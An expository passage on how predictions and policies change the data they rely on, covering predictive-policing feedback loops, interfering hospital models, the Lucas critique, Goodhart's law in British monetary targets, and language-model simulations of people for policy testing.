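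Kleywegt and colleagues mention that some practitioners already knew of the effect. But the paper's evidence consists of proofs and simulations, so it doesn't show how much money any real airline has lost because of the effect.

### Patrols and recorded crime

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes crimes that residents report from crimes that officers discover on patrol. Officers can discover crimes only where the software has sent them.

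An urn of colored balls represents the process. Each red ball is a recorded crime in neighborhood A, and each black ball is one in neighborhood B. Every morning the police draw a ball, put it back, and send their one officer to that neighborhood. If the officer discovers a crime, the police add another ball of the same color.

Suppose both neighborhoods have the same crime rate. The share of red balls eventually settles at a level that depends on luck in the early draws. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every final share is equally likely, so the police may end up permanently convinced that A has nine times as much crime as B. An officer who chose a neighborhood by tossing a fair coin each day would discover that the rates were equal.

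Ensign and colleagues prove that if the rates differ even slightly, say 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B, the share of patrols sent to B approaches 100 percent, but extremely slowly. Starting from 100 recorded crimes in each neighborhood, and leaving luck aside, B would reach 90 percent of the patrols only after more than three trillion crimes. For rates this close, early luck affects the split of patrols far more in practice than this long-run trend does.

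The effect is faster when the crime rates differ more and the police discard old records. Ensign and colleagues tested this with data on drug crime in Oakland, California, that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled for a 2016 study. They took the starting number of balls from police records, with 609 for the neighborhood with the most recorded crimes and 379 for the next. For the true crime rates, they used estimates of drug use based on public-health surveys. By those estimates, the first neighborhood should have received 56.7 percent of the patrols. When each ball had a 1 percent chance of disappearing every day, the simulated police were sending nearly all their patrols there within 1,000 days.

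Reports from residents weaken the loop, since people can call the police from a neighborhood that officers never visit. If reports and discoveries count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first neighborhood a share of about 60 percent, only three percentage points too high. This estimate assumes residents report crime at its true rate wherever the patrols go. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial program, runaway feedback still seemed likely even when the data included many reports.

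Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the data by discarding a larger share of discovered crimes in places that officers visit more. If 90 percent of patrols go to neighborhood A and 10 percent go to neighborhood B, the police drop 90 percent of the crimes they discover in A and 10 percent of those in B. If the two neighborhoods have equal crime, they might produce 90 records and 10 records, and the police would keep 9 from each. Survey researchers use the same principle when they give less weight to people they were more likely to interview.

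A police department can filter its records this way without changing the software. In 300 simulated one-year runs, PredPol's uncorrected predictions varied wildly between runs. With the correction, they fluctuated around the right ratio but were still very noisy. The method needs officers to keep visiting both neighborhoods, because a place with no patrols produces no discoveries to reweight. Ensign and colleagues warn that the method may fail if reported and discovered crimes don't follow true crime rates, for example if officers make more arrests for the same conduct in one neighborhood than in the other.

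Los Angeles and other American cities were using PredPol when they wrote, but both their study and Lum and Isaac's simulate what the software would have done in Oakland. The simulations show that the loop can arise from plausible numbers, but not how much it distorted patrols in the cities that bought the program.

### Three ways for hospital models to interfere

When a hospital uses several prediction models, a warning from one can change the data that another relies on. Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this in a 2023 paper, using records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Their models predicted death and acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) in the first five days after admission. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports the losses in three scenarios.

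| Scenario | Whose warnings changed the data | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital retrains its death model once | The death model's own | 9 to 39 percent of specificity |
| Hospital builds a death model after using a kidney model | The kidney model's | 8 to 15 percent of specificity |
| Hospital uses both models at once | Each model's affect the other | 1 to 28 percent of effective accuracy |

Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly leaves unflagged, so lower specificity means more false alarms. According to HealthDay, the retraining figures are for a sensitivity fixed at 90 percent, which means the model has to flag nine in ten of the patients who die.

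Successful treatment can produce such a loss, as in an invented ward of 1,000 patients. Of these, 100 look severely ill, and 45 of them would die without a warning. Another 5 will die among the other 900, and nothing in the records sets them apart. A model that flags the 100 severe cases catches 45 of the 50 deaths (90 percent) and raises 55 false alarms, for a specificity of 94 percent. Doctors then respond to the warnings and save ten of the severe cases, which leaves 40 deaths. A retrained model has to flag all the severe cases and about a fifth of the other patients to catch 90 percent of those deaths, or 36. It raises 244 false alarms, and its specificity is 75 percent.

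The ward has lost a fifth of the model's specificity and ten fewer patients have died. Vaid's percentages likewise measure how well the models perform, not how the patients fare. The extra false alarms still have a cost. Girish Nadkarni, one of the study's senior authors, lists unnecessary testing and higher spending in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*

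The second scenario in the table is harder for a hospital to notice. Kidney injury can lead to death, so doctors who prevent it also prevent some deaths. The records then show patients who arrived with failing kidneys and survived, and a team that uses them to build a model that predicts death will underestimate how dangerous those early signs are. The team may not know that a kidney model was in use. Since nobody knows all the links between outcomes, Mount Sinai concludes that data from any patient whose care a model influenced may be unsuitable for training further models.

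When both models run at once, one can make the other's prediction out of date even if neither is retrained. Suppose both make predictions from the same measurements of a patient. If a doctor acts on one prediction and the patient's condition changes, the other prediction no longer reflects that condition. The hospital could take new measurements and run the other model again, but that can be expensive or impractical.

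The researchers simulated doctors' responses to warnings in this study, so the size of the losses depends on how often the simulated doctors act and how often their action prevents the outcome. Real responses vary, and *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* points out that the same model with the same threshold can produce different outcomes depending on how a hospital uses it. An average compliance rate can also hide which patients received the treatment. The simulation is therefore better evidence that models can interfere with one another than of how much they do so on a particular ward.

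Vaid and colleagues recommend that developers simulate their plan for updating a model at each hospital before installing the model there, and that hospitals record when and how predictions influence decisions. Most proposed remedies depend on that record, but many hospitals can't supply it. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* notes that hospitals may not record whether anyone used the model for a given patient.

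Keeping old data seems to help. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes another study of hospital records, in which repeated updates could increase false alarms while the AUC looked stable. Retraining on the full history was more robust than updating on recent data alone. This fits the airline example, where using a long history slowed the decline. But a hospital's old records go out of date as its patients and treatments change. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) therefore argues for collecting current data from some patients whose doctors see no score, much as Norwell could hide some scores from its managers.

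### Several models retraining together

The hospital's two models belong to one organization, which could coordinate them. But often several organizations learn from the same people without coordinating. Travel times depend on the routes that all the navigation apps recommend, and users' responses to online advertising depend on what every platform shows them. Banks that use similar risk models affect the same markets.

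Adhyyan Narang and colleagues extended the theory of performative prediction to several learners in 2023. Each learner has its own model and measure of error, but its data depend on the models that all the learners deploy. A set of models is performatively stable if no learner could lower its error on the current data by switching to a different model.

This differs from a Nash equilibrium, in which no learner could do better by switching models, even after accounting for how the switch would change the data. The test for stability holds the data fixed, so a learner that could predict the change might do better with another model, just as the optimal forecaster of the biased coin did better than the stable one.

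Suppose that Norwell divides its staff among regional offices, and each office trains its own model to predict resignations. Employees talk across offices, so every forecast affects everyone:

resignation rate in each office = 4% + 0.3 × the sum of all the offices' forecasts.

Each office sets its next forecast equal to its latest resignation rate. The table shows what happens with one to four offices if all the forecasts start at 4 percent.

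| Offices | 1st forecast | 2nd | 3rd | 6th | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 5.2% | 5.6% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 6.4% | 7.8% | 9.5% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 7.6% | 10.8% | 18.7% | 40.0% |
| 4 | 4.0% | 8.8% | 14.6% | 39.7% | never |

No single office has a strong effect on resignations. If the others kept their forecasts fixed, each office's retraining would settle within a few rounds. But every office responds to resignations that all of them have helped raise, and with a fourth office the combined feedback is too strong for retraining to settle.

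Narang and colleagues proved that joint retraining converges under a condition that Farina and Perdomo quote. The condition uses the ratio εβ/γ from the theorem for a single model, calculated for each learner, with ε now measuring how far that learner's data shift when anyone's model changes. Retraining converges if the square root of the sum of the squared ratios is below 1. For Norwell, this value is 0.3 times the number of offices, which is 0.9 for three offices and 1.2 for four. Farina and Perdomo point out that the condition becomes harder to meet as the number of learners grows.

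An office would struggle to discover how much its own forecasts contribute to resignations across the firm. Suppose three offices each accurately forecast a 40 percent resignation rate, and one of them stops using scores. The sum of the forecasts drops from 120 to 80 percent, so resignations drop from 40 to 28 percent in every office. Someone who compared the office without scores to the other two would find no difference and conclude that the scores had no effect. If the other two offices keep retraining their models, resignations fall to 10 percent in all three offices, which means that dropping one office's model has prevented three-quarters of the firm's resignations.

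Farina and Perdomo's 2026 paper removes the limits on the number of learners and the strength of their influence by accepting a mixture of models, as in the single-model case. If every learner uses a no-regret algorithm on its own data, even without knowing that the others exist, the record of all the models they deployed together forms a stable mixture. The remaining error is at most the largest average regret of any learner.

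For Norwell's four offices, a suitable algorithm is to forecast the average of all past resignation rates instead of the latest rate. The forecasts are then 4, 8.8, 11.7, 13.8, 15.5 and 16.9 percent. They rise much more slowly than before, but they don't stop rising. The theorem still holds because, in the long run, no fixed forecast would have had a noticeably lower average error on the resignations that occurred.

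The stable mixture is also harder to use with several learners, because it consists of combinations of models. Suppose two navigation apps both switch between a northern and a southern route, but never recommend the same one at the same time. The mixture contains two combinations, one in which the first app sends drivers north and the second sends them south, and one in which they do the reverse. If each app independently picked one of its old models at random, both would send their drivers down the same road half of the time. Those combinations never occurred in the record, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. Competing companies would need a shared schedule or a shared random signal to reproduce the mixture.

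Farina and Perdomo cite earlier proofs that, even with a single learner, a stable model can have the highest error of any model once its effect on the data is counted. They leave open how people would have to respond for stable models to also be optimal.

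## Policy models undermined by their own use

The airline whose full-fare sales spiraled down could forecast those sales accurately only for the number of seats it was already holding back. Governments can make the same mistake with a whole economy. The American economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the models governments used to compare policies could forecast the next few quarters well and still be no help in choosing a policy.

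### Lucas's argument

The large economic models of the 1970s combined equations for consumption, investment, prices and much else. Lucas summarizes such a model as

next period's economy = F(this period's economy, policy, θ, chance),

where θ stands for the numbers that economists estimate from past data, such as the share of extra income that households spend. To compare two policies, an economist puts each into F, keeps θ the same and looks at the difference.

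Lucas objected that the equations describe decisions by households and firms, and that these decisions change when policy does. People choose what seems best for them given the prices, taxes and incomes they expect, and their expectations depend on how the government usually behaves. A new policy therefore changes their expectations and decisions, which shifts θ. An economist who keeps the old θ is predicting what people would do if they never noticed the new policy. Lucas concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". This argument is called the Lucas critique.

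He used "policy" to mean a rule that people can learn, not a single action. A central bank that has always raised interest rates when inflation rises is following its existing policy when it does so again.

The argument also applies to firms. Norwell's first retention offers cut resignations from 30 in 100 to 15 in 100, but employees weren't expecting them. If the firm repeats the offers every December, employees will start to count on them, and anyone who doesn't get one may see that as a reason to look for another job. The firm therefore can't use its records of the first offers to predict how well routine ones will work.

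Lucas accepted that the economic models forecast well, and he attributed this to forecasters repeatedly refitting their equations and correcting them for recent errors, much as engineers retrain a model. Forecasters also rarely used data from before 1947, although more data should have improved their estimates if the parameters θ had been fixed. Refitting tracks θ as it drifts, which keeps the next forecast close to the truth, but it can't show how θ would change under a policy that nobody has tried.

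### Inflation and unemployment

Lucas's main target was the Phillips curve, a pattern in which unemployment is low when inflation is high. Many economists had concluded that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas showed how the pattern could appear in the data even if no government could permanently lower unemployment this way.

Suppose a baker finds that bread is selling for 4 percent more than expected. People may want more bread, in which case baking more would be profitable. Or all prices may be rising, in which case the baker is no better off. The baker can't tell which, so he bakes a little more. Unexpected inflation therefore raises output and employment, while expected inflation doesn't.

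The following numbers are invented, and they use unemployment where Lucas used output. Let

unemployment = 6% − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

For many years inflation has varied around 2 percent, and 2 percent is what people expect. An economist who has no data on expectations finds that

unemployment = 7% − 0.5 × inflation

fits every year perfectly. According to this equation, 6 percent inflation would bring unemployment down to 4 percent. The government raises inflation to 6 percent and keeps it there. Each year, people's expectations move half of the remaining distance toward the new rate.

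| Year of the new policy | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment forecast by the old equation | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6% | 2.0% | 4% | 4.0% |
| 2nd | 6% | 4.0% | 4% | 5.0% |
| 3rd | 6% | 5.0% | 4% | 5.5% |
| 4th | 6% | 5.5% | 4% | 5.8% |
| Eventually | 6% | 6.0% | 4% | 6.0% |

The first year seems to confirm the equation, but unemployment eventually returns to 6 percent, with inflation four points higher than before. If the economist refits the equation once people expect 6 percent inflation, it becomes 9% − 0.5 × inflation, which fits the recent data as well as the old one fitted the earlier data. By the new equation, 10 percent inflation would bring unemployment down to 4 percent. A government that repeatedly refitted the equation and acted on the result would keep raising inflation.

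The 0.5 can change too. In Lucas's model, a baker judges a surprising price by how much of the past variance in such surprises came from the baker's own market. If half did, the baker treats 2 of the 4 points as a real gain. If a new policy makes general inflation less predictable, tripling its variance, the share falls to a quarter and the baker treats only 1 point as real. A government that often surprises people with inflation therefore gets less from each surprise.

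Expectations can also make a policy more powerful than a model predicts. An investment tax credit refunds part of what a firm spends on new machines. The leading estimates of its effect assumed that firms expected any change in the credit to be permanent. But governments offered the credit to lift investment during slumps, so firms had reason to expect it to end and to buy machines before it did. Lucas calculated the effect of a credit that is absent for five years on average and then lasts for one year. It was about 4.5 times the standard estimate, though he expected that allowing for delays in investment would reduce the figure.

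Lucas's examples prove that θ can shift and that the error can be large, but they don't show how far θ shifts in a real economy. The size of the shift depends on how quickly people notice a new policy and how much they care about it.

### Britain's money targets

Charles Goodhart of the Bank of England had made a similar point at a conference in Sydney in 1975. He had been observing what happened when central banks tried to control the amount of money in the economy, and he said that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". This became known as Goodhart's law. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes the remark as a humorous throwaway line, based on limited observation rather than any deeper theory.

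According to *A transactions demand for money*, a 1978 Bank of England article, the demand for money seemed stable at the end of the 1960s, meaning that economists thought they could predict how much money people would hold from a few facts such as incomes, prices and interest rates. If so, a central bank could influence spending by controlling the amount of money, but it had to choose which money to count. In Britain, M1 was cash plus deposits that people could withdraw on demand, and M3 also included savings and other term deposits.

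*The 1981 Budget*, by the historian Duncan Needham, describes how the British authorities used this finding. In 1971 they abolished the limits on bank lending and planned to control M3 through interest rates instead. The next year the government aimed for 5 percent economic growth. According to the Bank's equations, M3 would have to grow by about 20 percent to allow this without a significant rise in interest rates. Officials made that forecast an unpublished target, but M3 grew by 27 percent. For the following year they set an unpublished limit of 15 percent, and M3 grew by 25 percent.

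The missed targets alone don't prove that the equations had failed, because the prime minister, Edward Heath, resisted the higher interest rates that might have slowed lending. A fairer test is whether the equations still worked when given the actual incomes, prices and interest rates. Graham Hacche ran this test at the Bank in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974), using equations fitted to data from 1963 to 1971. The M3 equation predicted too little growth in nine of the next ten quarters. In eight of them, it missed by more than twice its standard error, which a sound equation should do about once in twenty quarters. The M1 equation missed by that much only twice.

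Hacche thought the 1971 reform was the main cause. Banks had begun to compete for large deposits by paying market interest rates, which gave companies a new reason to hold deposits counted in M3. The equation explained M3 better when he added the interest rate on these deposits, but he warned against relying on the new version.

Lucas's argument only partly explains this episode. Companies could not have adjusted their behavior to the 20 percent target, because it was secret. They responded instead to the better interest rates banks offered after the reform. But the reform was part of the same attempt to control M3, so the case fits Goodhart's remark.

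Goodhart relied on a comparison between the measures of money that central banks targeted and those they didn't. Banks chose whichever measure had had the most stable relationship with incomes. By 1975 many such relationships had broken down, and he recalls that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the chosen measures. A chosen measure would probably have become less reliable even if no one had tried to control it, because the best record is usually partly due to luck. But luck alone should have left it about as reliable as the others, so if it became less reliable than they were, as Goodhart remembers, luck isn't the whole explanation.

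Britain first published a money target in 1976, after the relationship had failed. Hotson, a former junior economist at the Bank, writes in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (2010) that the published targets never rested on a stable equation. Their purpose was to restrain public spending. Needham quotes a Bank director who hoped that a public target would put "a tighter rope round the Chancellor's neck". From December 1976 the targets used £M3, which left out deposits in foreign currencies.

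| Year | Measure | Target for growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–73 | M3 | 20%, unpublished | 27% |
| 1973–74 | M3 | 15% at most, unpublished | 25% |
| 1976–77 | M3 | 12% | 10% |
| 1977–78 | £M3 | 9–13% | 16% |
| 1978–79 | £M3 | 8–12% | 11% |
| 1986–87 | £M3 | 11–15% | 19% |

Margaret Thatcher's government gave the targets a larger role. In 1980 it announced four years of falling ranges for £M3 growth, from 7–11 percent down to 4–8 percent, to reduce inflation. £M3 went far above its range, but inflation still fell from 22 percent in May 1980 to 13 percent the following January. Hotson reports that Gordon Richardson, the Bank's governor, compared £M3 to a thermometer that shows warm weather when the park outside is covered in frost, and so is probably broken. The authorities cut interest rates while £M3 was still over its target.

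In a 1986 lecture published as the Bank of England's *Financial change and broad money*, the next governor, Robin Leigh-Pemberton, admitted that £M3 had met only two of its last six annual targets, one of which the government had first raised. He traced the problem to velocity, which is total income divided by the amount of money. The velocity of broad money had risen fairly steadily from the end of the Second World War until 1979, except in 1971–73, but had fallen by about 4 percent a year since 1980. When velocity falls by 4 percent, 12 percent more money goes with only about 7.5 percent more income, instead of the 12 percent it would if velocity were constant, and so with less inflation than the old relationship implied.

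The attempt to control money helped distort the figures. From 1973 a scheme called the corset penalized banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Hotson explains that once the government abolished exchange controls in 1979, banks could avoid such limits by making loans from abroad, which the figures didn't include. The authorities also sold more government bonds than they needed to cover the deficit, which lowered £M3 without requiring higher interest rates.

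But relationships also failed where there was little attempt at control. M1 was never the main target, and its equation had kept working through the 1970s. Then banks began to pay interest on current accounts, and by 1982 the Bank economist who updated the M1 equations considered them "useless for policy". Leigh-Pemberton also emphasized deregulation and competition between lenders. Accounts that paid no interest or required seven days' notice fell from 71 percent of the big London banks' deposits in 1980 to 41 percent five years later. The British case therefore supports a weaker claim than Goodhart's law. A regularity can fail when the institutions behind it change, and an attempt at control is one of the things that can change them.

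The government suspended its target for £M3, a measure of broad money, in October 1985. It set a new target for 1986–87, but £M3 growth exceeded it by four percentage points. Hansard (1987), the parliamentary record, confirms that the government set no broad money target for the following year.

### Expectations, control and corruption

A third warning from the 1970s is Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell. He argued that the more officials use a social statistic to make decisions, the more people are tempted to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was an experiment in Texarkana that paid private contractors more if pupils did well on a test. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to questions on the test.

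One case at Norwell shows how the claims of Lucas, Goodhart and Campbell differ, though all three can seem to make the same point, that people react to being managed. Suppose the firm finds that employees who have a monthly talk with their manager resign half as often as the rest.

Norwell might start arranging talks for anyone with a high risk score. Employees would then learn that an invitation means the firm expects them to leave, and the talks would no longer reassure them. This is Lucas's problem, because the firm measured the effect of talks when invitations carried no such message, and its new policy would change what employees expect.

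Or Norwell might order every manager to hold monthly talks. Perhaps only considerate managers used to hold them, and their consideration kept people in their jobs. Once inconsiderate managers hold them too, the talks no longer help predict who is likely to stay. This is Goodhart's problem, in which a statistical regularity collapses because the firm tried to use it. Here it collapsed even though every manager followed the order honestly and no employee's expectations needed to change.

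If Norwell pays managers a bonus for each talk, some will record talks that never took place, and others will cut useful conversations short to fit in more talks. This is Campbell's problem. The records become less accurate, and the managers become worse at their jobs.

Performative prediction is broader than any of these because it requires no rule, target or incentive. If a manager reads an employee's score and becomes colder toward that person, the prediction has affected the outcome. But it is narrower in that it applies only where there is a prediction, which excludes cases such as managers falsifying a count of talks in a firm that makes no forecasts.

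The categories overlap. Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of the Lucas critique, since the people under control usually have a reason to adjust their behavior. He adds that the authorities may also change their own behavior, or ignore manipulation, so that they can claim success. The most familiar version of his law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her wording is closer to Campbell's law because it is about the quality of a measure. Goodhart's original remark was about a relationship between two quantities, which can break down even when people measure both correctly.

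### When every bank uses the same risk model

Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, applied Goodhart's law to banking in a 2002 paper, *The Emperor Has No Clothes*. Banks commonly measure the risk of their investments with value at risk, the loss they should exceed on only a small share of days, such as one in a hundred. They estimate it from past price movements, set limits on it, and sell investments when they go over a limit. Since the 1990s, regulators have also used it to decide how much capital large banks must hold.

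Danielsson objects that the estimate treats price movements as something a bank's own actions can't affect. That assumption is reasonable for one small bank. But if many banks own similar investments and use similar models, a rise in volatility puts them all over their risk limits at once. They all sell, prices fall, and volatility rises again. The model can't predict this because it was fitted to data from calm periods, when banks weren't forced to sell together.

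Suppose a group of identical banks hold as many bonds as their limits allow when daily volatility is 0.2 percent. Bad news raises volatility to 0.25 percent, so each bank has to sell a fifth of its bonds to get back under its limit. A bank selling alone could stop there, but suppose the group's sales raise volatility by another 0.02 points for every tenth of their bonds sold. After the first sales, volatility is 0.29 percent, so each bank has to bring its total sales to 31 percent of its original bonds. Those further sales raise volatility again, and the selling stops only when volatility reaches about 0.33 percent and the banks have sold 39 percent of their bonds. By following their limits correctly, the banks sell almost twice as much as they would have needed to if their sales had not affected volatility.

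Something similar happened in Japan in 2003, when the yield on ten-year government bonds rose from about 0.5 percent in June to about 1.6 percent in September, enough to reduce the price of such a bond by around 10 percent. Japanese banks owned many of these bonds. As prices became more volatile, the banks' measured value at risk went up, and many sold bonds to stay within their limits, which pushed prices down further. Traders called the episode the "VaR shock". Japan's economic prospects were also improving that summer, which would have raised yields anyway, so not all of the rise was due to the risk models.

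A forecast of low risk can partly undermine itself by letting banks buy more of an investment than they could all sell at once, which makes a later fall in price worse.

### Small changes and short horizons

Policymakers who had read Lucas still needed forecasts. One common defense of the old equations was that people adjust slowly, so the equations should stay roughly right for a few quarters. Lucas had already called this hope "both false and misleading". Some policies change behavior immediately. If a government announces a temporary income tax, people know that their incomes will recover, so they keep spending almost as much as before. The share of after-tax income they spend jumps at once, and a forecast based on the old share is wrong from the start. Even when people do adjust slowly, a government that looks only a few quarters ahead misses the later harm. In the table above, it would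 have seen only the 4 percent unemployment.

Eric Leeper and Tao Zha offered a more careful defense in *Modest Policy Interventions* (2003). They argued that the equation stays roughly the same unless an action is unusual enough to make people think the policy itself has changed. When an action is within the range people are used to, their expectations change little. They proposed a statistical check for whether an action is modest in this sense and, using American data, found that modest actions by the central bank could still have useful effects.

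Inflation and unemployment show how such a check could work. Suppose inflation averages 2 percent, with a standard deviation of one point and no connection between one year and the next. A single year at 3 percent is unremarkable, so people go on expecting 2 percent, and the old equation correctly forecasts unemployment of 5.5 percent. But if the government takes the same small step eight years in a row, the steps together amount to a new policy. Average inflation over those years is 2.8 standard errors above 2 percent, which gives people good reason to expect 3 percent from then on, and unemployment returns to 6 percent.

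This defense covers many routine decisions, such as whether to raise interest rates this month or next, but not the decisions for which a government would most want a model, such as adopting a new tax system or a new way of controlling inflation.

### Do the equations really shift?

If Lucas was right, equations that describe behavior should change when policy visibly changes. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (1995), Neil Ericsson and John Irons searched the economic literature for cases where researchers had shown this and found almost none. Keynesian economists who had looked for such shifts in the 1970s generally concluded that something else had caused inflation and unemployment to rise together.

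Even the failure of the money equations has another explanation. Hendry and Ericsson reported in 1991 that an equation for British M1 stayed stable through the 1980s if it included the interest people could earn on current accounts. Hacche had found something similar for M3 when he added the interest rate on large deposits. In both cases, the earlier equations may have failed because they left out an interest rate that had hardly varied before. Economists could repair the equations afterwards, but in 1971 they had no data to estimate how strongly people would respond to interest on deposits, because the old rules had prevented banks from competing on those rates.

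The tests may also be too weak to detect the shifts. In 2001 Jesper Lindé simulated an economy in which Lucas was right by design. People in it formed their expectations rationally, and policy changes had important effects on the estimated equations. Lindé then applied the usual test to samples about as long as those economists have, and it often failed to detect these effects. Because policies seldom change, and other things change at the same time, finding no shift in a few decades of quarterly data is only weak evidence that an equation will survive the next policy change.

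### Models built on deeper parameters

Lucas proposed that economists should estimate how behavior depends on policy, instead of assuming that behavior is fixed. In the inflation example, they would estimate the equation that includes expected inflation, because that equation holds under both policies, and then work out what inflation people would expect under each. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* describes an early way to do this, which was to rerun two existing American models with expectations that responded to the policy under study. Later economists went further and built models from "deep parameters", such as how much people value leisure or how patient they are, which they assumed government policy doesn't affect.

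Nobody can be sure that a parameter is deep enough to stay the same when policy changes. In Lucas's model, the 0.5 in the inflation equation depends on how unpredictable inflation has been, although it seemed to describe people's nature. Patience may also depend on whether people have lived through a period when inflation destroyed their savings.

Herschel Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* discusses a more basic objection by Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon, who showed that Lucas's remedy is open to his own critique. The remedy compares policies as if each would last forever and people believed it would. But economists make the comparison to persuade the government to change its policy. People who know that governments take such advice will expect further changes, so they won't treat any policy as permanent. Grossman responded by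 also modeling how the government chooses its policies.

These models have also had trouble fitting the data. They include people's expectations but can describe them badly. In 2003 Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer compared models in which people look ahead with simpler ones based only on past values. They found that some of the forward-looking models were less stable when policy changed, although economists had adopted such models partly to avoid that problem.

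Economists have recently tried to avoid both the fixed equations and the need for a complete theory of behavior. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (Kitagawa and Martinalli, 2026) builds on a method by Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf, and by Régis Barnichon and Geert Mesters. The method starts from how the economy has responded to news about future interest rates. Economists who know the response to news about rates in each future quarter can combine these responses to predict the effect of a path of rates that the central bank announces in advance. The measured responses include the changes in people's expectations, so the Lucas critique doesn't apply to the result.

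The method requires the economy to respond in proportion to news, so that news of a rise twice as large has twice the effect. Economists must also have measured the responses to many separate kinds of news, but the historical record contains only a few. Kitagawa and Martinalli used three to study which path of interest rates the American central bank should have chosen at the start of 2006 for the next eight quarters.

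They compared this method with the older one, in which the central bank surprises people every quarter and they never learn to expect it. Interest rates recommended under the older method were much higher than those the bank actually set. To reach them, the bank would have had to surprise people by a large amount for several quarters in a row, and people would probably have noticed. By Leeper and Zha's standard, this is not a modest intervention. Kitagawa and Martinalli accept the older method only for modest changes over short periods. With announcements instead of surprises, they recommended a moderate increase followed by cuts.

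That recommendation allows for uncertainty in the estimates. Economists usually treat their best estimates as exact when they choose a policy, and doing so here produced a path of a different shape. Kitagawa and Martinalli compared the two approaches in simulations, measuring how much worse each choice was than the best one available to someone who knew the true responses. In the median case, treating the estimates as exact made the expected loss about three times as large when the bank made announcements and almost eight times as large when it relied on surprises. A central bank can therefore address the Lucas critique and still choose badly because it trusts its estimates too much.

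All of these methods need a record of how people reacted to something similar. No such record exists for an unprecedented policy, and some researchers now use language models to simulate the people it would affect.

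## AI systems that simulate an institution before acting on it

To test a new rule on simulated people, developers write a persona for each one, a short description of age, job, income and attitudes. They give a language model the persona and the proposed rule, and ask what this person would do. They combine the answers into a forecast, repeat the process for other versions of the rule, and recommend the version that best meets some goal, such as minimizing resignations. Researchers call the simulated people agents, or digital twins if each one copies a real person.

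Software can also search for the rule, as in *LLM Economist* (2025), where a planner looks for better tax rates while simulated workers respond to them. *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal, 2026) proposes having a language model choose a policy, such as a change in interest rates, and a conventional economic model calculate the result. The language model then receives the new state of the economy and a reward, and chooses again. The reward depends on the policy's calculated consequences, not on how sensible the language model's explanation sounds.

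### A simulated lockdown

Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026), in *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, simulated how people in the United Arab Emirates changed their movements during the COVID-19 pandemic. They wrote ten personas, one Emirati and nine expatriates, with different occupations and attitudes to risk. For each date, they gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite a persona, the date, and a 0-to-100 index of how strict the government's restrictions were. The model returned six probabilities, including the chance that the person would go to work and the chance that they would use public transit. The system averaged each probability over the ten personas.

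The real data were Google's figures for how far activity in six kinds of places was above or below its level before the pandemic. To turn probabilities into such figures, the system used a straight line for each kind of place:

predicted change = α × average probability + β.

If α were 100 and β were −90, a 0.5 chance of going to work would become a 40 percent drop. Koaik and colleagues fitted α and β to data from April 2020 to March 2021, used the next six months for validation, and tested the system on dates from October 2021 onward. They compared it with gradient boosting, a standard statistical method that combines many small decision trees. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) errors in percentage points.

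| Place | Gradient boosting | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces | 70.5 | 7.6 |
| Shops and recreation | 23.2 | 14.4 |
| Parks | 28.1 | 18.9 |
| Groceries and pharmacies | 28.3 | 45.7 |
| Transit stations | 38.7 | 52.6 |
| Homes | 6.1 | 15.4 |
| Average | 32.5 | 25.8 |

The simulation's average error was 20.7 percent lower than gradient boosting's, but only because gradient boosting did very badly on workplaces. Over the other five kinds of place, the simulation's average error was higher, at 29.4 points compared with 24.9. Koaik and colleagues suggest that the language model does well when people make a deliberate decision in response to a policy and badly when they follow a routine. The test covered only ten dates. With one persona instead of ten, the simulation's average error rose to 32.2 points, about the same as gradient boosting's.

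Koaik and colleagues then changed the policy in the simulation. On April 15, 2020, the strictness index was 90, and the simulation predicted that 93 percent of people would stay home. It predicted 73 percent at an index of 60 and 95 percent at 100. These results are plausible, since stricter rules keep more people home and the effect levels off. But nobody knows how many people would have stayed home that day at an index of 60, and Koaik and colleagues say that the exercise doesn't establish causal effects. A government choosing between 60 and 90 would be relying on predictions that the error figures don't cover.

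### Products and prototypes

The lockdown simulation is a research prototype, but companies already pay for simulated customers. *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) reports that the American pharmacy company CVS Health used 400,000 twins in the autumn of 2025 to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. The technology comes from the startup Simile, whose clients also include the consultancy Deloitte and the finance app Wealthfront. According to IT Brew's *How CVS Health is dabbling in digital twin technology* (2026), the CVS twins draw on almost 3 million responses from more than 400,000 people who gave consent. CVS itself puts their accuracy at 85 to 95 percent compared with traditional research studies.

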